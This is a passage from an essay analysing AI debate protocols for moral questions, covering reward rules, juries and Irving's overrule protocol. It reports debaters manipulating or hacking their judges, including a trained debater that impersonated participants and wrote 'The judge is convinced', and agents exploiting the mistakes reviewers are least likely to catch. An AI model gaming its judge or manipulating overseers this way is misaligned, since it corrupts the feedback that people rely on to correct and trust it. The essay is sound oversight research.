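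For instance, Alice might persuade one judge that a patient who consents to an exception isn't wronged by it, using "consents" to mean "knowingly agrees". She might persuade another that this patient consented, using the word to mean that he signed an admission form. Both judges could be right about their claims, but it doesn't follow that this patient wasn't wronged. Some debate protocols penalize such shifts in meaning, but the prover-estimator protocol doesn't.

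The safety case compares a debate with a hypothetical process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and consults judges about each line of argument. As this example suggests, judges consulted that way can miss a change of meaning that one person thinking about the whole case would catch. The process therefore isn't obviously the kind of reflection that should count, even for someone who thinks suitable reflection defines the right answer to a moral question and so couldn't be wrong. The safety case's designers hypothesise only that the process would give true answers to the research questions they have in mind.

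A developer can look for all these faults without choosing a metaethical view. The views disagree again about the judge who has none of these faults but always favours the larger group. A realist can say she is wrong because promises really do matter. On a reflection-based view, she is wrong only if more thought would change her mind. For a cultural relativist, she is wrong if her group's standards give promises more weight. A simple subjectivist must say she is right if she has reported her attitude correctly. An expressivist can disapprove of her verdicts, but that disapproval is also an attitude.

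### From a truthful model to a good answer

Researchers sometimes argue that if debate made a model truthful, it would solve all of alignment, because we could ask the model what the right thing to do is. In his October 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects this argument as a motte and bailey, meaning that its defenders argue for a modest claim and then rely on a bolder one. The modest claim is that scalable oversight will lead to any conclusion that a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. The bolder claim is that the model will therefore answer questions about values truthfully. Michael doesn't think anyone has a feedback signal that could train a model to do that.

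Michael describes two gaps. In ordinary training, one person (the principal) tells the AI what to do, and another (the overseer) rates the result. The overseer sees the instruction but not what the principal had in mind, and Michael calls the difference between the two the specification gap. For example, the hospital's ethics committee might write "save as many patients as possible" and assume that staff will keep their promises. An overseer who had only the written instruction would reward Alice for a verdict that the committee never wanted.

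A developer could let the principals do the rating themselves, but principals differ, so they need to hear different arguments. A doctor who thinks a promise must be kept however many lives are at stake has little use for survival figures, though a colleague might decide the question on them. Michael concludes that no single debater could serve everyone. The model that stands in for human judges during training would also have a harder task than it would on questions of truth, where every overseer could follow the same norms of evidence. On questions of value, it would have to imitate many kinds of people, and it might do badly at imitating people unlike those in training.

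Michael considers the other gap, which he calls the idealisation gap, the bigger problem because "what you think you want is often not what you want". Suppose the committee's chair judges the debate herself and sincerely says she wants to save the most patients. She might have wanted something else if she had thought about how patients would react to a broken promise. A developer would like feedback from this wiser version of the chair, but can only get it from the chair as she is.

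The idealisation gap is the difference between the judge's actual verdict and the one they would reach after suitable reflection. How much it matters depends on the metaethical view. For a simple subjectivist, the verdict only has to match the judge's present attitude. If suitable reflection determines the answer, the verdict is wrong to the extent that it differs from the reflective one. For a realist, the judge could be wrong even after suitable reflection.

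Michael proposes an experiment he calls specification sandwiching, in which a naive principal works with an AI to understand what they really want and how to express it. When an audience member asked how anyone would know that the new specification was better, Michael answered that the principal should be able to look back and see that they had been mistaken. He admitted that someone could manipulate the principal into saying this, but he hopes researchers can identify the conditions in which people would be wrong to say it and design the process to avoid them.

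Looking back is a weak test without those conditions. Alice might persuade the chair that promises are a superstition, and the chair might later be grateful to her. The experiment with ChatGPT's moral advice suggested that people may not notice what has influenced them. So the test depends on knowing which kinds of influence are legitimate, and Michael says researchers will need moral assumptions to decide that.

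A defender of truthful debate could reply that there is a true answer to what the chair would conclude after suitable reflection, at least when her reflection would lead to only one conclusion, and that debaters could argue about that instead. This answers the objection in principle but doesn't supply the missing feedback, because the verdict that decides the reward still has to come from the chair as she is now.

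### Can philosophy withstand the pressure?

The UK AISI safety case avoids many of these difficulties by excluding questions that involve value judgements. It still assumes "good human input", meaning that human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Its designers expect random mistakes to average out in training but worry about systematic ones. Wei Dai, who has written about the role of philosophy in AI safety, questioned this assumption in the comments on UK AISI's post in 2025.

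Dai worried that debaters would confront judges with questions unlike any the judges had considered before. A judge might then answer in confusion, fall for a strange argument that works on her like a software exploit, or need a long time to think. He argued that people handle unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, which is slow.

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the safety case and lead author of the 2018 debate proposal, broadly agreed. Irving has written elsewhere that systematic human bias could make even a complete debate, with every argument included, unsafe before any problems with training arise. He suggested protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions drift too far from those people normally answer well. Researchers could also express part of a subject in code or formal proofs, so that less depends on human judgement. Dai replied that formal solutions to philosophical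 problems have tended to look good at first and then turn out to be flawed, citing decision theory as an example. Irving thought such theories could still be useful within limits, as Newtonian physics is.

Dai's main argument was that human philosophy is path-dependent, because people readily accept wrong ideas and are hard to talk out of them. He pointed to the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and to analytic philosophers who confidently disagree with one another and rarely change their minds. He hopes that people can make progress if left alone, but thinks the process "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure".

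To see why pressure matters, suppose a judge could hear the same arguments in many orders. In 95% of the orders she becomes convinced that the hospital must keep its promise, and in the other 5% that the hospital may break it. Either way, she then stops listening to objections. If the order were random, she would very probably conclude that the hospital must keep its promise, but if Alice chose the order, the judge would always conclude that the hospital may break it. Bob's presence should stop Alice from choosing the order freely, but the verdict might then depend on which debater had more control over the order, and hardly at all on the judge's strong tendency to favour keeping the promise.

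Dai's examples don't prove his claim. If there are moral facts, philosophers who contradict each other can't all be right, but they could disagree for many reasons besides the order in which they met the arguments. The experiments in which the order of cases changed philosophers' ratings are more direct evidence, although they measured changes in single answers and not lifelong commitments. A realist would conclude from path dependence that some paths lead to false beliefs, but on a reflection-based view there may be no single correct answer.

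Later work at the institute partly supports Dai's worry about pressure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues discuss "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that optimisation pressure leaves AI research agents making mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about safety research, but the argument applies equally to a debater that has learned which moral arguments a judge can't fault.

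*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also raises the concern that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that aren't independent. Suppose Bob compares the hospital's promise to a wedding vow, a soldier's oath and a parent's word to a child. If each comparison were separate evidence worth 0.5 on the log-odds scale, an undecided judge should end up 82% confident in Bob's position. If all three appeal to the same feeling about broken promises, they may be worth little more than one, and the judge should end up near 62%. Someone would have to decide how much the comparisons overlap, and on a moral question people are likely to dispute that too.

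### Staying where judgement is reliable

Irving answered Dai by extending the comparison with physics. Suppose people have a theory, A, that works within limits, and AI systems have discovered a better theory, B, that people can't assess. People may still know where they have tested A. Debaters could then argue about whether a question lies within those limits, which should be easier to judge than B itself. If it lies outside them, the answer is that A doesn't settle it. Irving said this would restrict what people could do with their AI systems, because the systems would know B but people couldn't use it. He thought that might be acceptable unless success depended on having B, for example because of competition from rival AI systems.

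This is a sensible reply for questions with a track record. Measurements that disagreed with Newtonian physics began to show its limits long before relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it. Nobody has such measurements for moral judgement. A developer might instead trust verdicts that people agree on and that stay the same under reordering and rewording. But many Europeans in 1700 would have considered it settled that slavery was permissible. A realist will say that stable agreement can be wrong. So will most people who think that reflection determines the answer, since those Europeans might have changed their minds if they had thought harder.

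The boundary can also be part of the moral dispute. Bob might say the hospital question is about an ordinary promise, well within the trusted domain, while Alice might say that an emergency with six patients takes it outside. To decide between them, the judge has to say whether the emergency matters morally, which she was already finding difficult.

Still, Irving's proposal would improve on a rule that forces a verdict, because a debate that ended with "people's judgement doesn't settle this" would at least not train a model to give a confident answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expresses a similar hope that when an answer depends on a disagreement between people, an AI system can usually fall back on inaction or return the question to them for more thought. It also gives an exception, a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve left or right. The hospital is in much the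 same position, because patients may die while the committee deliberates. The committee would have to decide without help from the debate.

### A separate problem?

Another commenter in the UK AISI thread thought that Dai and Irving were mixing questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find with questions that have no true answer, where people have to weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. The commenter put ethics and decision theory in the second group. The commenter agreed that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but called this "totally orthogonal to getting debate to work in the technical sense".

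That is a fair defence of the safety case, which leaves value judgements out. The distinction also shows that the theorems about debate are most useful for questions whose answers exist but are hard to find, since they show how to find such answers with little human effort. But it is a substantial claim in metaethics that ethics has no true answers, and realists reject it. On a reflection-based view, at least some moral questions also have answers that are hard to find, because what a person would conclude after long thought can be a fact that is very hard to discover.

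Even if the commenter is right about ethics, the problems become connected once a developer rewards debaters for moral verdicts. The debate is then a kind of moral deliberation, and the reward influences which considerations people hear, in what order, and when they stop. Forged letters, shifting definitions and triple-counted comparisons are bad ways to decide what we want, even if there is no independent moral truth to discover.

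*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, a post responding to Dai's concerns, defends a more ambitious version of the separation. It argues that once we have an aligned AI at least as good at metaethics as we are, we can tell it to do the thinking for us. That might work if the AI became good at metaethics without depending on the verdicts in question. But a model rewarded according to judges' moral verdicts would have learned what to say about promises from whatever persuaded those judges, so we would have little reason to trust its opinion on whether they were right.

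## Can the rule be improved while the verdict still decides the reward?

A developer can keep the judge's opinion as the only source of reward and still change how that opinion becomes a score, what the debaters know about the judge, or which conclusions the judge may reach. Several of these changes would help on moral questions, mostly by removing influences on the verdict that nobody would defend as reasons for it. Some researchers would instead reward debaters for something besides the verdict.

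### Graded scores

A win-or-lose reward encourages a debater who is behind to take risks, as Bob did earlier with his misleading claim. Kovařík and Carey point out that such a debater might also complicate the debate on purpose, to make the outcome less predictable. Bob could bring in contract law, the hospital's finances and three thought experiments, hoping a confused judge will side with him by accident.

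Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge give Alice any score $a$ between −1 and 1, with Bob receiving $-a$. If the score follows the judge's confidence, as in Bowman's example, Bob no longer benefits from confusing the judge when doing so lowers his average score. Irving and colleagues add that some risks are useful, because a losing debater may look for a subtle argument that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. Under a graded score, Bob would still gain from that search unless the expected loss from failing outweighed the expected gain from succeeding.

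Whether a debater gains from taking risks also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in Alice's answer, and a risky claim would move that confidence to either 99% or 75%, with equal chances. If her reward is $2c-1$, where $c$ is the judge's final confidence in her answer, she loses on average by making the claim, because her average confidence falls to 87%. If her reward is the log-odds of $c$, she gains on average, because log-odds rise steeply as confidence nears 100%. She starts at 2.20 and would end at either 4.60 or 1.10, an average of 2.85.

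On moral questions, a graded score doesn't change which answer the judge prefers, so a debater who can choose still benefits from picking that one. It also gives more weight to confident judges. Suppose one judge ends 95% confident that the hospital must keep its promise and another ends 60% confident that it may break it. A win-or-lose reward counts the two verdicts equally. With a reward of $2c-1$, where $c$ is the judge's confidence in the winning answer, the first verdict is worth 0.9 to the winner and the second only 0.2. That would make sense if the first judge were more reliable, but nobody can check whether she is, and she may just be more dogmatic.

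### Assigning and swapping sides

A developer can assign sides at random so that debaters can't choose the judge's favourite answer. The debater who draws the unpopular side will then often lose despite arguing well, so the developer might run the debate twice, with the debaters swapping sides, and add up the results.

Suppose that, on the log-odds scale, Alice's best case for yes is worth $a_Y$ and her best case for no is worth $a_N$, while Bob's are worth $b_Y$ and $b_N$. Two judges start with the same log-odds $\ell_0$ for yes. Alice argues for yes before one judge and for no before the other, so her total score is

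$$(\ell_0+a_Y-b_N)-(\ell_0+b_Y-a_N)=(a_Y-b_Y)+(a_N-b_N).$$

Swapping sides and taking the total removes the prior, but it also removes the difference between the two answers. If both debaters can make a case worth 2.0 for yes and 1.2 for no, the total is zero, and it would also be zero if the better case were for no. Swapping sides is therefore a good way to find out which debater argues better, but the total doesn't measure which answer has the better arguments. Training on the total also doesn't teach the model which answer to give. A developer who wants an answer has to use the individual verdicts, which still contain the prior.

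The effect of speaking order is easier to correct. Irving and colleagues suggest holding each debate in both orders, which doubles the judge's reading. They also mention *komi*, the 6.5 points the second player in Go receives for moving second. If a developer held many debates in both orders and found that speaking first was worth 0.4 in log-odds, the developer could subtract 0.4 from the first speaker's score. Irving and colleagues aren't sure how to ask judges for scores this precise, but think win-or-lose verdicts would work if they were noisy enough compared with the first speaker's advantage.

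This correction works as well for moral questions as for factual ones, because measuring the effect of order doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, a single number corrects only the average effect. When the philosophers judged trolley cases, order affected their opinions of the switch case more than their opinions of the footbridge case, so a fixed handicap would be too small for some debates and too large for others.

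### Paying for the change of mind

A developer could give a handicap for the judge's prior as well. In Oxford-style debates, the audience votes before and after the speeches, and the side that gains the most support wins. A developer can do the same with one judge by recording her confidence before she hears either debater and again at the end. If $c_0$ is her initial confidence in Alice's answer and $c_1$ her final confidence, Alice's reward is

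$$\ln\frac{c_1}{1-c_1}-\ln\frac{c_0}{1-c_0},$$

and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign.

Suppose the judge starts 80% confident in answer A and ends 65% confident in it. Her log-odds for A fall from 1.39 to 0.62. The debater defending A wins on the final verdict, but the debater defending B would win if debaters were rewarded for moving the judge toward their answer.

| Reward | Debater for A | Debater for B |
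|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | +1 | −1 |
| Final confidence, $2c_1-1$ | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Change in percentage points | −15 | +15 |
| Change in log-odds | −0.77 | +0.77 |

In the toy model from earlier sections, the judge's final log-odds for the right answer are $p+e+r$, where $p$ is her prior, $e$ the net weight of sound argument and $r$ the net effect of presentation. Subtracting her initial log-odds leaves

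$$(p+e+r)-p=e+r.$$

If the reward is the change in the judge's log-odds, her prior has no effect on it. A judge who starts 75% confident in the wrong answer and hears arguments, with no tricks, that favour the right one by $e=0.8$ ends at only 43% for the right answer. Two debaters rewarded for her final agreement would therefore both choose the wrong one. Under the log-odds reward, the debater with the right answer earns 0.8 and its opponent loses 0.8. When both choose the same answer, the developer can give both zero. Each debater then does better by choosing the right answer, even if every judge in training leans the wrong way.

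The judge's final verdict may still be wrong, so a developer who makes this change to the reward shouldn't use the verdict as the answer. The benefit is that, if training works, the debater learns to open with the answer that has the better arguments, even when most judges would need several more debates to accept it.

#### Log-odds or percentage points

Organizers of public debates usually report the change in percentage points, which is simpler but makes the score depend on the judge's prior again. The table shows how many percentage points a judge moves, from different starting levels of confidence, when an argument adds 0.8 to the judge's log-odds.

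| Confidence before | Confidence after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8% | +9.8 |
| 50% | 69.0% | +19.0 |
| 90% | 95.2% | +5.2 |
| 99% | 99.55% | +0.55 |

If reward is measured in percentage points, the same argument earns about 35 times as much before an undecided judge as before one who is 99% sure. Choosing between percentages and log-odds doesn't affect who wins a single debate with a known result, because the two always move in the same direction. The choice matters when debaters face many judges or can't predict how an argument will go.

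For example, suppose a judge is 90% sure that the hospital must keep its promise, and the debate is equally likely to move her one unit of log-odds either way. She will end at about 96% or 77%, which average to 86%. Her average change in log-odds is zero, but the debater who argues against her view gains 3.6 percentage points on average. A model rewarded for the change in percentage points would learn to take the side the judge initially disfavors in debates like this, even though the arguments are evenly balanced.

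Whether this is a fault depends on the judge. If her 90% were well calibrated, debates in this example would favour her view about 68% of the time, and the average change in points would be zero. The unpopular side gains only when the judge was more confident than the arguments justify, and perhaps such a judge should become less sure. But on a moral question, nobody can tell whether she was overconfident or whether her conviction was sound and the debaters failed to find the arguments for it.

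Measuring in log-odds avoids this bonus for unpopular answers but brings back the incentive to gamble at the extremes. Arnesen and colleagues found that debaters trained on the log-odds of the judge's confidence lost more often than those trained on plain confidence. They rewarded the judge's final confidence rather than the change in it, so their result is only a warning that the scale can affect how well training works.

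#### What the change of mind leaves in

The toy model assumes that judges weigh arguments the same way regardless of what they believed beforehand. Data from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggest this is roughly right for some judges and badly wrong for others. Among the 45 people in the main debate group who began with a false general belief, about 9 chose the right specific answer before the debate and about 20 did afterwards. The debaters defending the wrong answers would have won 25 to 20 on final verdicts, but those defending the right answers would have won by 11 on votes gained.

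When GPT-5.2 judged the same debates under instructions to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 17% to 6%, so the wrong side would have won under both rules. The false belief had affected how this judge weighed the arguments, and subtracting its initial opinion doesn't correct for that. Suppose the arguments for the right answer are worth 2.0 and those for the wrong answer 1.2, but a judge who holds the false belief gives half weight to arguments against it. Her opinion then moves by $1.0-1.2=-0.2$, and the debater defending the wrong answer earns the reward.

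Even with an unbiased judge, the reward includes $r$ as well as $e$, so a debater who moves the judge with a touching story gets the same reward as one who moves her equally far with a good reason. For their detective experiment, Liu and colleagues also used an additive model, in which a manipulated speech adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of its side. Subtracting the judge's starting point would leave that amount in the reward.

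Sometimes the judge's prior is also her best protection against tricks. Suppose she starts at 95% for the right answer ($p\approx2.94$ in log-odds), the arguments favour it by 0.8, and Bob uses a trick that moves her 1.0 towards the wrong answer. She still ends at 94%, so Bob loses under the ordinary rule. If the reward depends on movement, Bob wins by 0.2. This is a serious drawback on moral questions, because some moral beliefs deserve to be very firm. A debater who lowered a judge's confidence that slavery is wrong from 99% to 95% would earn 1.65, more than twice as much as the debater for B in the first example. A developer could leave such questions out of training, but would have to decide which convictions are too well founded to reward anyone for weakening.

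Paying for movement is therefore a good remedy for debaters who cater to the judge, and a poor one for debaters who manipulate her.

### Hiding the judge

A developer can also keep debaters from learning what the judge believes. This works when judges' leanings vary, but fails when most judges lean the same way or when training always uses the same judge model. Hiding the judge's beliefs also prevents an honest debater from noticing that the judge has misunderstood the question.

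Michael and colleagues consider the opposite change, letting debaters gather information from the judge before they commit to an answer. They warn that a debater could use this to get the judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer that goes against her own interests or violates wider moral norms. For example, Alice might ask the judge, "Do you agree that a hospital exists to save lives?" and then present the promise as an obstacle to that purpose.

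Requiring debaters to state their answers before they learn anything about the judge could resolve much of this conflict. They couldn't choose an answer to please her, but they could still correct her misunderstandings. They could also tailor their arguments to her, but as long as both debaters can do so, this seems much less harmful than letting the answer itself depend on the judge.

Nobody can hide the judge completely from a debater that meets her thousands of times. A former champion in parliamentary debating makes a similar point in the discussion of *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, a 2026 post about borrowing rules from competitive debate. The champion compares training against biased judges to the trends that lead competitive debaters to adopt buzzwords. Debaters can learn what a circuit's judges tend to reward without knowing who will judge the next round.

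### Ties and "it can't be settled"

Under the simplest rule, the judge must pick a winner even when neither answer deserves to win. Irving and colleagues would let a debater claim ignorance if it can defend that claim.

They show how this might work with a long game such as Go. Suppose the debate allows 100 moves, and Alice says this is too few to show who would win. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If he can't, Alice has justified her plea of ignorance without needing to know who would eventually win.

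To do something similar for the hospital question, a developer could allow a third answer, "people's judgement doesn't settle this", and use a panel of five judges. Suppose Alice answers yes and Bob gives the third answer. They debate, and Alice wins only if at least four judges side with her. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of accepting her final claim, she wins with probability

$$5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.34.$$

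Alice would do better to give the third answer too. If each judge had a 90% chance of accepting her claim, she would win 92% of the time and should answer yes. Yes becomes the better answer when that chance is above about 69%. A model trained this way would learn to give a definite answer only when a large majority of judges could accept it, which seems much better than learning to say yes whenever 51% might agree.

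The developer still has to choose how large the majority must be. If three votes out of five were enough, Alice would win 68% of the time with the same judges, each 60% likely to vote for her, and the model would learn to say yes. No experiment can show which threshold is right for moral questions. The third answer also gives no protection against a mistake that nearly every judge shares, since a debater who appeals to that mistake will easily get four votes.

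If the debaters agree, the developer can call a tie and give both a reward of zero, but should not give them more. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters have an incentive to collaborate once one debater's gain no longer equals the other's loss. Two evenly matched debaters expect an average reward of zero from competing, so even a reward of 0.2 each for a tie would teach them to agree that no question can be settled. A reward of zero avoids this but teaches the model little, as Wells and colleagues found when both of their debaters proposed the same solution.

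### Punishing misleading conduct

A judge can also take reward away from a debater if the opponent shows that the debater misled her. Michael and colleagues gave their judges different instructions from what Irving and colleagues had in mind, because their own debaters were far from perfect. An honest debater can make a mistake that looks like a lie, or have a dishonest opponent convince the judge that they lied. Michael and colleagues expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters get stronger, presumably because strong debaters make fewer innocent mistakes and can defend themselves against false accusations.

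Some misconduct is easy to recognise without knowing the right answer. In one run reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with a weakened judge and no opponent, Alice learned to impersonate other participants and to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced". A developer can forbid these on any subject, as well as threats and bribes, which Kovařík and Carey mention as possible tactics. They note that a threat or promise can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes that it can.

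The instruction would therefore help the judge catch a forged letter from the patient or a false claim about the five patients' chances. It helps much less when Bob calls Alice's proposal a betrayal. Alice may say the word is manipulative and Bob may say it is accurate, and a judge who already thinks the hospital must keep its promise will probably agree with Bob. A developer who relies on such a judge to punish manipulation may end up punishing debaters for using one side's moral vocabulary.

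### Several judges

Replacing one judge with a jury makes the reward less dependent on one person's peculiarities. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied debates in which the debaters break a claim into smaller and smaller ones. They show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which tested their idea. If every jury member has different weaknesses, an argument that exploits one member's gains only one vote.

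Several questions about the design remain open, including how to use jurors' confidence, how varied the jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to combine people with AI models. In the test, voting helped human judges somewhat, but larger panels of models were not reliably better.

A small calculation shows why adding jurors may not help much. Suppose that on 20% of questions every judge makes the same mistake, and that on the other 80% each judge is independently right 80% of the time. One judge is right on

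$$0.8\times0.8=64\%$$

of all questions. A majority of three is right about 72% of the time, and no jury, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time.

Model judges often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. Combining models that make different mistakes might help more, but the designer would need to know which cases each model gets wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that asking one model repeatedly and counting its answers as a jury's votes adds little when the errors are correlated. Stronger judges were less swayed by an answer's position and length, but were still affected.

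Shared mistakes matter more when debaters are involved, because debaters can learn which claims trigger them. The 20% figure in the example applies to questions as they happened to come up, but a debater who learned to end every debate on a claim that the whole jury gets wrong could raise it to 100%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that a jury has to be robust on the worst claims debaters can reach, not just on average. The October 2026 study couldn't test this because its debaters argued for fixed statements.

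On moral questions, the choice of jurors may also decide the answer. The October 2026 study begins with a saying among trial lawyers that cases are won or lost in jury selection. If a developer knows that most doctors would break the promise and most patients would keep it, they can choose the hospital's answer by choosing how many of each to recruit. A varied jury makes it harder for one group's opinion to pass as everyone's, but someone still has to decide which groups to include and in what proportions.

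### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving proposed a protocol that would tolerate a judge's systematic mistakes without anyone having to find them. A developer can reduce random mistakes by asking a question many times and averaging the answers, but this doesn't help if the judge always gets a certain kind of claim wrong.

Irving's protocol is for debates in which Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. It works as follows:

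1. The developer assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions from some distribution $\mu$, without assuming anything about which questions those are.
2. Bob chooses a test that marks the questions on which he will overrule the judge. It may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$.
3. Alice and Bob debate until they reach a question for the judge.
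4. If Bob's test has marked that question, he supplies whatever answer he likes. Otherwise, the judge's answer stands.

Alice wins only if her argument survives every choice Bob could make. Bob could choose to mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and replace the answers to those questions with correct ones. So if the judge makes no more mistakes than the developer assumed, an argument that survives can't depend on the judge's mistakes.

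For example, suppose Alice's case rests on 100 small claims of equal weight, she needs the judge to accept more than half of them, and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. If all 100 are equally likely under $\mu$, Bob can overrule five. Alice still wins if the judge accepts 60 claims, since at least 55 remain, but if the judge accepts only 53, Bob can reduce the number to 48 and make her lose. Irving's rule therefore favours conclusions that rest on many considerations, as does the limit on sensitivity described by Li and colleagues. But their limit helps Bob catch Alice when she misreports what the judge would say, whereas Irving's rule also allows for the judge being wrong.

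The hospital debate in the earlier table depended on a single moral claim, that saving five lives justifies wronging one person in this way. If Bob can mark that claim, he will reject it and Alice will lose. Her loss doesn't prove that the hospital must keep its promise. If Alice argued for keeping the promise instead, Bob could overrule the judge about the same claim and win again. The developer should conclude that the judge's opinions are too uncertain to support either answer, which seems a fair description of the case.

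Bob can't write out his whole test, because it has to classify every question that might come up. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question comes up, the developer asks Cliff whether to overrule the judge, then resets him so that he can't adapt his answers to the course of the debate. The developer also tries Cliff on a random sample from $\mu$ to check that he doesn't mark too many questions. Alice and Bob both know how Cliff will behave. Irving admits that Cliff may have to think out a great deal in advance. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is less sure what limited ones could achieve.

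#### Which questions count?

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on the distribution $\mu$. Irving considers two kinds, one over the questions people normally encounter and one over the questions trained debaters bring to the judge.

Suppose $\mu$ covers ordinary questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Questions about scarce drugs and broken promises might be one in a million, so the judge could be wrong about all of them without violating the assumption. Bob could also overrule her on all of them, and Alice could never establish anything about these subjects. Someone in the discussion of Irving's proposal made the same point with an imaginary judge who always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of all the answers such a judge could give, so Bob could overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose unless she could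 prove her claim without the judge.

If $\mu$ covers the questions that come up in debates, Bob can no longer dismiss a whole subject as easily. The developer can identify these questions by watching the trained debaters. But the assumption that the judge is right on 99% of them is much harder to believe, because the debaters have learned to bring her the questions that help them win. The distribution also changes as they learn, so a limit that was reasonable early in training may not be later.

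#### How would anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai objected that experiments can't establish $\varepsilon$ for many of the questions we want people to answer, because there are no true answers to compare theirs with. Irving replied that we can sometimes get more accurate answers with more effort, for instance by giving a team of experts more time. If we also know $\mu$, comparing quick answers with careful ones would help us estimate how often the quick ones are wrong.

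This reply is somewhat persuasive on moral questions. Suppose a judge answers 200 small questions about promises in a minute each, and an ethics committee later spends a day on each one and reverses 12 of her answers. The developer might initially estimate her error rate at 6%. For someone who thinks the right moral answer is the one people would reach after suitable reflection, this comparison at least measures the right kind of thing. But the committee could share the judge's mistakes, and in the experiments with philosophers, expertise and reflection did not remove the effects of order and wording. The true error rate could be much higher than 6%, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

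Irving's other suggestion was that the developer raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", though he expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way. In safety research they can see when progress stops, but on moral questions they could see only how often Alice still managed to establish an answer. They would then be setting $\varepsilon$ by how many moral questions they wanted the model to answer, which has no connection with how often the judge is wrong.
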